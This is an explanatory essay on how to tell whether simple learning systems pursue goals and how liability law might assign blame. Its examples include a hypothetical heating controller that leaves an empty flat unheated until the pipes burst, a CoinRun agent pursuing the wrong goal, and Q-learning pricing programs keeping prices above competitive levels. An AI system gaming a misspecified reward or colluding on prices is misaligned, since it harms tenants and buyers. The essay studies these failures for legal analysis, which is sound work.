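# Goal-directed behaviour in simple learning systems and AI liability law

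## What are simple learning systems, and when does the law make someone pay for harm?

A simple learning system is a computer program that learns one narrow task from feedback. It has no general knowledge and usually cannot plan. Companies use these programs, or larger related ones, to set prices, place orders on stock exchanges, choose the next video and run the heating in buildings. Some have learned behaviour that would be unlawful if a person did it on purpose. In economists' experiments, for instance, pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Liability law determines who must pay for harm or face punishment for it. Most of it developed around people, who have intentions and can be careless. It is hard to apply to a program that stores what it has learned in a table of numbers but still behaves as though it had a goal.

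In a hypothetical case, a property company fits a learning heating controller in each of its rental flats. The controller's only score, set by the maker, rises when it uses little energy and falls when a cold tenant turns up the dial by hand. In January a tenant goes abroad for two weeks and the temperature outside drops to −12 °C. The controller leaves the heating off and scores well, because it is using little energy and no one is there to turn up the dial. The pipes freeze and burst, and water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. No one had instructed or programmed the controller to let the flat freeze, and nothing in the device had broken.

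### How the controller learns

The maker used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Once an hour the controller reads its situation (engineers usually say "state"), which has four parts: the temperature indoors, the temperature outdoors, the time of day, and whether the tenant is at home, out for a few hours or away for longer than a day. It then takes one of two actions, heating on or heating off. An hour later the reward function, the designer's rule for scoring the system during learning, gives it minus one point for every kilowatt-hour used and minus five if the tenant turned up the dial. The controller gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action.

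To keep the table small, the maker sorted the readings into five bands for indoor temperature, four for outdoor temperature, four for time of day and three for the tenant's whereabouts, which makes 240 possible situations. The controller can take two actions in each, so everything it learns is stored in 480 numbers.

Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way of filling in that table. Each entry estimates the long-run reward of taking one action in one situation. The entries can start at any value, and after every hour the program corrects one of them. In the notation of *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), slightly simplified, the correction is:

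Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the situation at the start of the hour, and a is the action the controller took.
- Q(s, a) is the table entry for that pair.
- r is the reward for the hour just gone.
- s′ is the situation at the end of the hour, and max Q(s′, a′) is the higher of its two entries, in other words the best that the controller can expect from there on by its own estimates.
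- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which sets how far a single experience moves the entry.

The term in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate, based on the last hour, and the previous value in the table. The program moves the table's value toward the new estimate by a fraction α of that difference.

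Suppose that the tenant is away on a cold evening and that the entries for "on" and "off" both stand at −4.0. (They are negative because every reward in this scheme is zero or a penalty.) Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and let the best entry for the next situation be −3.0 whichever action the controller takes. If the controller leaves the heating off, it uses no energy, so r is 0 and the entry for "off" becomes −4.0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−3.0) + 4.0], or −3.87. If on another such evening it turns the heating on and uses two kilowatt-hours, r is −2 and the entry for "on" becomes −4.0 + 0.1 × [−2 − 2.7 + 4.0], or −4.07. After one try of each, "off" is ahead. If the tenant never came back, the entry for "off" would settle at 0 and the entry for "on" at −2.

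When the tenant comes back, they may find the flat cold and turn the dial. But with γ at 0.9 per hour, a penalty one day away has only about 8% of the weight of an immediate one, and a penalty two weeks away has almost none.

The temperature bands are the other cause of the damage. Suppose the tenant went away for several long weekends in November, when it was 3 °C outside. The flat cooled to 11 °C, the energy reading stayed at zero, and nothing bad happened. The coldest outdoor band covers everything below 5 °C and the coldest indoor band everything below 12 °C, so on a January night at −12 °C the controller uses the same row of the table as it did on those weekends. Even the burst would not be recorded in that row, because the reward function does not include water damage.

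More learning would not obviously have helped. *Data-driven control of micro-climate in buildings* (2020) notes that table-based Q-learning is certain to converge on an optimal policy if the program can observe its situation fully and explore without limit. The coarse bands prevent full observation. Even when both conditions hold, the policy is optimal only as measured by the reward function. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, argues that the main risk comes from how designers specify the task at the outset, because a learned policy can be optimal for the task as specified and still fail to serve the task's purpose.

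The methods described here are ordinary. Researchers have used table-based Q-learning for lighting, heating and ventilation since the early experiments with learning in buildings, and Ihianle et al. (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, still test it beside newer methods. It did rather well in their comparison, with few interventions and the most comfort per unit of energy. Rewards based on energy are also normal. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019), earlier studies all computed the reward from energy cost, thermal comfort or a mixture of the two.

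A similar failure can occur in current engineering. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learning system for hotel cooling valves. Their reward function penalises energy use above a target but gives no bonus for using less. They deliberately set that bonus to zero because it would have rewarded the system for closing a valve even as the guests' comfort collapsed.

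The invented controller is unrealistic in having no safety limits. Ali and colleagues put fixed limits around the learned policy that learning cannot change. The rule-based controller used as the baseline in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) keeps heating an empty home to 18 °C. Google's *New safety software for the Nest Thermostat* describes a "Safety Temperature", a minimum, set by the owner, at which the thermostat turns on the heat even if the owner has switched it off. One line of code setting such a minimum would have prevented the damage to the flat, which will matter in deciding whether the maker took reasonable care.

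### Learners with and without a model

The controller is a model-free learner, which means it has no internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Nothing in its 480 numbers represents the fact that an unheated flat gets colder.

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the alternative, a model-based learner. It first estimates from its data how the world responds to each action, and then plans by computing the best policy for that estimated world. In the flat, the program would record how often each action in each situation led to each possible next situation. With 480 situation-action pairs and 240 possible next situations, it would have up to 115,200 probabilities to estimate, which helps explain why engineers often prefer to do without a model.

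A model-free learner can still produce behaviour that looks planned. Suppose the tenant usually comes home at six and turns up the dial if the flat is cold. The penalty first lowers the entry for "off" in the situation just before six. Repeated updates then carry that lower value back to earlier situations through the term γ × max Q(s′, a′). After some weeks the controller turns the heating on at four. An onlooker would say it is warming the flat for the tenant's return, and that description correctly predicts what it will do tomorrow. But the program chooses by looking up the larger of two numbers, without looking ahead.

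A model would not by itself have saved the pipes. A model-based controller with fine enough temperature bands might have predicted −2 °C indoors by Thursday and left the heating off anyway, because its reward function had no penalty for a frozen flat. The difference between the two devices might still matter to a lawyer, because only the model-based one stores a prediction of the frost.

There is also the matter of whether the system is still learning. While it is, the table changes every hour, and the device on the wall in January is not quite the device that left the factory. If the maker switches the updates off, what remains is a frozen policy, which only looks up the best entry and acts on it. Among the earlier building controllers that Ali and colleagues list, two ran on policies frozen at deployment, though one of those, from DeepMind, received periodic updates. Their own system falls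 in between. It learns at two each morning from recorded data, goes through a test on days kept out of the training, and if it passes, replaces the previous day's policy. (For now it only logs its advice on 104 cooling and ventilation units, while the hotel's ordinary controls keep working the valves.)

An expert witness can test a fixed policy repeatedly. If the system kept learning, though, the table it was using when the pipes froze may no longer exist by the time anybody sues, unless the deployer (the company that put the system to use) kept a copy.

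### How simple is simple?

Here "simple" describes the learner, whose behaviour can be intricate. The heating table has 480 entries, far fewer than the number of parameters in a current language model. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model for software agents among other uses. It has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and its training took about two months on 4,000 specialised processors, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*. That is roughly two billion parameters for every entry in the heating table. The strongest agents built on such models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to measurements by the evaluation group METR that Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

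A language-model agent differs from the table in kind as much as in size. If it were in charge of the same flat, it could write out a plan, and its training text would have mentioned frozen pipes many times. If it left the heating off anyway, people would argue over what it "knew". Nobody can have that argument about the table, because a person can read all of it in an afternoon. Simple systems are attractive test cases because any goal-directedness they have is open to inspection, so opacity can't explain a failure of the law to deal with them.

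### What liability is for

Something like the invented case happened in 2016, though no learning was involved. A faulty software update knocked Nest thermostats offline in winter. HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug* quotes an owner who had moved out of a house, left the thermostat at 60 °F (about 16 °C) and found every pipe frozen. According to the owner, customer support said the owner would first have to prove that the thermostat was the cause.

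Liability law routinely decides who has to prove what, and against whom. It has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation means that the neighbour with the ruined ceiling should not bear the cost of somebody else's device. To see how deterrence works, suppose an unprotected controller has a 1 in 200 chance each winter of causing €20,000 of damage, and a frost rule would add €15 to the heating bill. The expected damage is €100 per flat. A maker that never pays for burst pipes has little reason to add the rule, particularly if it advertises low bills, but one that has to pay will add it without being ordered to.

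Liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case the injured person sues, and a defendant who loses normally pays compensation. In American courts the person suing usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted defendant may be fined or imprisoned. US competition and securities law use both, so a trader can be sued for damages and prosecuted for the same conduct.

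The controller cannot be the defendant in either kind of case. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that no legal system they discuss treats an AI system as a subject of law, so a person or an organisation has to pay. The law has several ways of deciding who pays.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if the defendant meant well. The claimant must show what care the defendant owed, that the defendant failed to take it, and that this failure caused the damage.

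Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the reasoning is that someone whom the law allows to do a dangerous thing for their own ends should also bear the loss if it causes harm. The textbook example is blasting with explosives, where a person who breaks a neighbour's windows must pay for them however careful they were.

Product liability makes the producer or seller of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. In the European Union, a product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. American courts more often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. In principle, liability depends on the product rather than the producer's conduct, though American courts applying this test consider much of what they would in a negligence case.

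Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong, most commonly an employer for a wrong an employee commits at work. If the property company's fitter had carelessly disabled a frost setting, the company would pay for the fitter's negligence even if its managers had done everything right. The doctrine applies only when the other party has committed a wrong, and the controller cannot commit one because it has no legal duties.

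### The ladder of mental states

None of these forms of civil liability requires proof that anyone meant harm. Criminal law usually requires proof of some state of mind, and so do some civil claims, especially for fraud. The best-known classification of these states of mind is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt. It replaced older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" with four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them in that order, from most to least blameworthy.

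A landlord who turns off the heating in an absent tenant's flat in January can stand on any of the four rungs. If the landlord wants the pipes to burst, so as to drive the tenant out, that is purpose. New Jersey has enacted the scheme, and the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* define purpose as having the result as one's "conscious object". A landlord who only wants to save on gas, but is practically certain that the pipes will burst, acts with knowledge. One who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a burst and chances it is reckless. And one to whom the thought of frost never occurs, though it would have occurred to any reasonable person, is negligent. (For a crime, the Code demands a gross departure from reasonable care. An ordinary lapse is enough for a civil claim.)

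The act and the flood are the same in every case. Only the landlord's state of mind differs, and that can determine whether the result is a prison sentence, damages or, where a statute requires a purpose the landlord lacked, no liability.

The controller reliably did what the landlord did because that act had earned it reward, and it would have stopped if heating an empty flat had scored better. This resembles acting for a purpose, namely low energy use. The frozen pipes were a by-product that appeared nowhere in the table. In the other cases that trouble lawyers, the reward is more closely tied to the harm. A pricing program earns its reward through the high price itself, which competition law exists to prevent.

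One question is whether systems this simple pursue goals in any sense that should matter to the law, or whether talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe a table. The other is what lawmakers should do when such a system learns to cause harm that no person intended.

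## How can we tell whether a system is pursuing a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps people predict what the system will do. On this view, a table may have a goal only in the sense that it is convenient to describe it that way. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) sets out Dennett's three ways of making predictions. The physical stance uses a thing's physics, which is enough to predict how a rock will roll down a hill. The design stance uses knowledge of how the thing operates, as when an engineer looks up the larger of two entries in the heating controller's table. The intentional stance involves asking what the thing would do if it had certain beliefs and desires. This doesn't improve predictions about the rock, but it does help with the controller. The neighbour downstairs, who has never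 seen the table, can predict the controller fairly well by assuming that it is trying to save energy without making the tenant adjust the dial.

Dennett's idea does not require a system to be conscious, so it can apply to a table of 480 numbers. But it does not specify how much assuming a goal must improve predictions, or compared with what. An engineer who has the table can already predict every action perfectly, so assuming a goal would not improve that engineer's predictions.

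### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, chose a much weaker rival for the comparison, namely blind chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming a particular goal instead of random choice. In lightly simplified notation:

MEG(π, U) = max over m in M of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

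- U is the candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number.
- π is the policy under test.
- D stands for each decision in turn, and Pa_D for what the system can observe when it makes that decision.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1/|dom(D)| is the probability that a purely random forecast gives to each.
- M is a set of model policies for pursuing U, and m(D | Pa_D) is the probability that one of them gives to the choice the system actually made.
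- E_π is the average over the situations and choices that π produces.

M contains the most random, or highest-entropy, policy for each level of success possible in the task, so the forecast requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and competence. Since M covers every level of competence, a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

The paper's running example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then steps left or right. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. A mouse that steps at random scores 0, because no forecast of its steps beats a coin toss. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best model in M also gives that step a 90% probability. The average logarithm of the model's forecasts is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.693, for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the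 unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Each step by the 90% mouse multiplies the odds that it is pursuing the goal, rather than moving at random, by about 1.44 on average. After 20 independent steps, the odds have typically grown about 1,600-fold. The score therefore rises with the number of decisions, and a high score may just reflect a long record. A heating controller that chooses "on" or "off" every hour could reach 16.6 nats in a day.

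Some other properties of the score would surprise a lawyer. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident (the paper mentions a sign correction but does not use it). The score is also lower when the target is easier to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target region in steps and scored the best policy for each version. The score was 37.8 for the narrowest region and 18.9 for the widest. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares. The same behaviour can therefore score much higher for one goal than for another.

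In the case of the frozen flat, the goals "save energy" and "freeze the pipes" both predict that the heating stays off on a January night when the tenant is away, so records from that night support both equally. The goals predict different actions only when the tenant is at home. The controller then turns the heating on, which a system trying to freeze the pipes would not do. To separate an aim from a side effect, an investigator needs records of behaviour from situations in which pursuing one would require different actions from pursuing the other.

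Logs alone aren't enough to compute MEG either, because someone has to run other policies in the same environment. For the flat, that requires a working simulation. The analyst also chooses which outcomes to test, and a poor choice can make the score meaningless. For example, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is simply to take the actions that policy takes.

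### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts this with a rock that stops water because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's good result is accidental, because the rock would not have changed if the pipe had been wider.

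Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 by choosing right and 0.30 by choosing left. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its earlier choice depended on the consequences of that choice. Kenton and colleagues provide algorithms that use the results of such experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and what goals those decisions serve.

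A frozen policy generally fails this test. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, they treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not.

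Two heating controllers, one still learning and the other with a frozen policy, may behave identically until an electrician miswires them so that "off" runs the heater. The learning controller then receives energy penalties when it chooses "off" and eventually swaps its choices. The frozen one keeps choosing "off" and heats an empty flat for a fortnight.

A system's goal can still matter to a liability case after its policy is frozen. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so that process is useful to examine when assessing liability. Somebody chose the reward function, ran the training and decided when to stop. If the developer kept the training code, an expert can rerun it with the effects of the system's actions changed and see whether it produces a different policy.

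MacDermott and colleagues object that the same situation can be drawn as two different causal diagrams, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of them. They also prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer. They concede that their measure, MEG, covers only the situations a system actually meets, while the causal test covers what would happen if the situation changed.

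### Reading goals from the inside

Both tests treat the system as a closed box. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead tried to detect goal-directedness from the system's internals. They first generated policies with different degrees of goal-directedness in three ways: picking a policy at random, finding a near-optimal policy for a random reward function, and doing the same for a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few situations. They reasoned that sparse rewards favour policies that look far ahead. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely it is to arise under one of these methods than under a less goal-directed one, and estimated this ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples.

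Researchers tested a classifier for goal-directed policies on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten situations and four actions. The most informative clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same situation. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed chose such actions less often and kept more options available.

Xu and Rivera then tested Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies further on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On copies trained with a different set of problems, it gave the highest ratings to those with one-token feedback, lower ratings to those with ten-token feedback and the lowest to those with feedback on every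 token. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier detected differences in how the networks were trained, which are evidence of a goal only if sparse feedback gives a language model goals. The experiment did not test whether it does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a separate classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Their explanation is that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways. That may be right, but raw weights are harder to read than activations, and the classifier may just have been too weak.

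*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to combine both approaches. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on grid mazes. Turning or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, but adding a useless key did. In mazes without a door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers then used the model's activations to decode a rough map of where it represented itself and the target. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the errors came more from mistakes about the maze than from the lack of a goal. But altering activations in a single layer did not change the moves, and it is still unclear whether the map guides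 the model's behaviour.

A system as small as the heating table needs none of this apparatus. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree that a person can read. During training, the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to find the target wherever it was, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the target or the lava.

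### The reward is not always the goal

We cannot determine a system's goal just by reading its reward function, even when the developer wrote that function correctly.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The only reward was for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which during training had always led to the coin.

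To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, or only moving in that direction, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that the wall was not its goal. However, the component that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the component that chooses actions.

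The raw success rate would have hidden most of this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later retest in which a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels. That is only slightly more than the 55.5% a baseline agent achieved, because even a player that ignores the coin will often bump into it.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer sets a goal that is a poor stand-in for the intended one. The heating controller's goal was misspecified, so it scored well while the pipes froze. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly by its own reward function.

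A table can misgeneralise too. If the maker had included a heavy penalty for a frozen flat but trained the controller only in a mild November, the penalty would never have occurred and so would never have entered the table. In January, because the temperature bands were coarse, the controller would have used the same row as before. The maker could then show a court a faultless reward function, even though the range of training conditions was at fault.

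The remedy is to vary where the coin appears during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem as a lemma: if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but very different ones elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

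It is becoming easier to predict which wrong goal a system will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, most of which no agent had been trained to choose between. One fixed score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and a simple model of the training history predicted much of the pattern of preferences. If a deployer buys a system and retrains it, the system may therefore keep a goal from earlier training that the deployer never saw.

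### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whatever probe they use, because a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

Some of their cases are puzzles about the mouse. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of getting it as any other. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone that cannot move, so its behaviour is also the best available to it. In a third, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so every route is optimal. MEG handles these cases fairly well by giving a score of zero wherever choices make no difference to the outcome, though Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the third case this depends on how one sets up the model.

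Their question about how specifically to describe a goal is harder. Does the mouse want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? We can always add another condition to a goal, and past behaviour will often fit both versions. If two mice can watch each other, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Pricing programs that respond to one another's prices raise the same problem, so a method designed for a mouse acting alone may not work for them.

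Abel and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, reach a similar view from within the field. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C fits the goal "set the room to 20 °C", and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. They conclude that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the system's boundary is drawn and what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal. But they suggest choosing between frames by how well each predicts and explains.

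One can accept nearly all of this and still use the measures. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that anyone who uses a formal score has to state their interpretation, because the score is always relative to a named objective. In a legal dispute, the law and the parties' claims supply the objectives. For example, the question may be whether the program acted so as to raise the price or did something else that happened to raise it. A finer distinction, such as whether the mouse prefers cheddar to other cheese, matters only if the law draws it. Once the parties have named two goals, an experiment can often provide evidence for one over the other, as the permeable-wall experiment did. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

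### What a court could take from a score

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) designed a measure for investigations after an accident. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, they compare the system's policy with the best and worst that any reasonable policy could have done at bringing about the harmful event:

intention quotient = (P_system − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

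Each P is the probability of the event under a different policy: the system's own, the one that makes the event least likely, or the one that makes it most likely. The denominator is the "scope of agency". If it is close to zero, the system could hardly have affected the outcome, so the quotient is weak evidence of whether the system is pursuing a goal.

For the frozen flat, suppose the right choices could keep the chance of a freeze to 1%, the wrong ones could raise it to 90%, and the controller's policy made it 90%. The quotient is 1, the highest possible, and the scope of agency is 0.89. By this measure there is strong evidence that the controller was trying to freeze the flat, which is plainly wrong. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which restates the method, warns that a high value in a single situation may have other explanations. Cano Córdoba and colleagues recommend generating similar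 scenarios whenever the first result is unclear, and an expert should do so here even though the first result looks clear. If the tenant is at home on the same night, the heating comes on and the quotient falls to about 0. The average of the two scenarios is 0.5, which would count as "not enough evidence" under most thresholds.

A newer proposal, *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026), tries to score intention as a whole. An evaluator marks a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features drawn from American case law and philosophy, then averages the marks. The features are purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the test for deciding how much oversight a system needs, and say that nobody has yet validated it. It would be a poor test of intent in court, because the average can hide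 a lack of foresight when foresight is the specific legal question. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which is in the second-highest of the five bands.

A court could reasonably accept narrower findings, such as expert testimony that the harmful result was very unlikely to come from random choice, or that one of two named goals predicts the system's behaviour much better than the other across tests that the opposing expert can repeat. To support either finding, the expert would need a preserved copy of the policy and a credible simulation.

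No score in this literature has a threshold above which a system counts as having a goal, and scores from different tasks are not comparable. A high score also does not establish that the system foresaw anything, or what anyone at the company knew or wanted. Whether goal-directed behaviour without foresight could meet a legal definition of intent is a separate question.

The same tests can be relevant to what the developer should have done. Before selling the controller, the developer could have simulated two weeks in an empty flat at −12 °C and seen that the heating stayed off. The fact that this check was possible is evidence about whether the developer took reasonable care, however a court describes the controller's goal.

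## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

Economists often use simulations of this kind to study pricing programs. Many of these programs use Q-learning, the method behind the heating controller, and they often end up charging a supracompetitive price, which is one above the price that competing sellers would reach if each simply did its best against the others. Buyers then pay too much, whatever the cause. Economists usually use the word "collusion" only for cases in which sellers hold the price up by rewarding cooperation and punishing anyone who undercuts. Economists disagree about whether the programs do that.

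### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Most of the argument is about an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market, each selling one of two similar products. In each period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program then receives both prices and its own profit, and updates one entry in its table of value estimates. The programs cannot send each other messages and are not programmed to cooperate.

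Customers respond to the two prices according to a standard formula. Seller 1's sales are:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

- p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices.
- The number 2 is the quality of each product.
- The number 0.25 sets how different the products are to customers. With a smaller number, more of them would switch for the same gap in price.
- The 1 at the end represents the option of buying neither product.

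Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit, which is also the program's reward, is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

If each seller maximised its profit for a single period given the other's price, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 on each. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. A seller that then cut its price to 1.62 would earn 0.355 in that period, or 10% more, while the other's profit would fall to 0.24. The chance to gain by undercutting normally keeps prices down. Prices can stay high if a seller that cut its price would later lose more than it had gained, or if the program never learns that the extra profit is available.

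Each program stores the two prices from the previous period, because without memory it could not react to its rival. It therefore distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs at first choose entirely at random, and the probability of a random choice then falls as e^(−βt), where t counts periods. In the main version β is 0.000004, so after a million periods a program still chooses at random about once in 55 periods. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods.

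Across 1,000 sessions, the programs captured an average of 85% of the extra profit a single owner could make above the competitive level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

Programs could also set high prices because they had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested them in conditions where punishment could not work. Programs without memory, which cannot react to what a rival has just done, made profits only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.35) captured 16% of the extra profit.

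### The forced price cut

In the best-known test, Calvano and colleagues took two programs that had finished learning and forced one to undercut the other for a single period, at whichever price would earn it the most in that period. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the first program returned to its own in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whether the first cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut its rival earned less overall than if it had kept its price unchanged.

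Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness. After a slight cut, both programs lowered their prices well below the cut price before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues also took this as evidence of punishment, arguing that a system simply settling back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away from it first.

They also calculated how much profit each program lost by not playing its best reply to the other. The average loss was about 0.2%, and they concluded that even a very clever opponent would have little scope to exploit the trained programs.

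### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested that interpretation further in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods each and then froze the policies.

The high prices reappeared, averaging about 1.78, which is 67% of the way from the competitive price to the price a single owner would charge. The response to a forced cut reappeared too. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices went back to their earlier pattern. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later.

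Next they forced one program to raise its price to the single owner's level. This helps the rival, which gains customers, so a policy for discouraging undercutting would seem to have nothing to punish. But the rival's price dropped in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. (Epivent and Lambin had already reported the same response in this simulated market.)

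The two responses look alike because the tables are frozen. Without learning or random choices, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so a computer can trace all 225 starting points to where they end up. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so these programs return to their old prices after any disturbance. Training made returns more frequent and faster. Trained pairs returned in 99% of trials and took about five periods, while pairs with random tables returned in 70% and took 14. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, a return from every starting point in 92% of sessions, and took it to mean that the programs systematically restart cooperation.

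Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired programs that had trained with different partners. Over 2,000 such pairings, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the single owner's level. What the programs had learned kept prices high only with their original partners.

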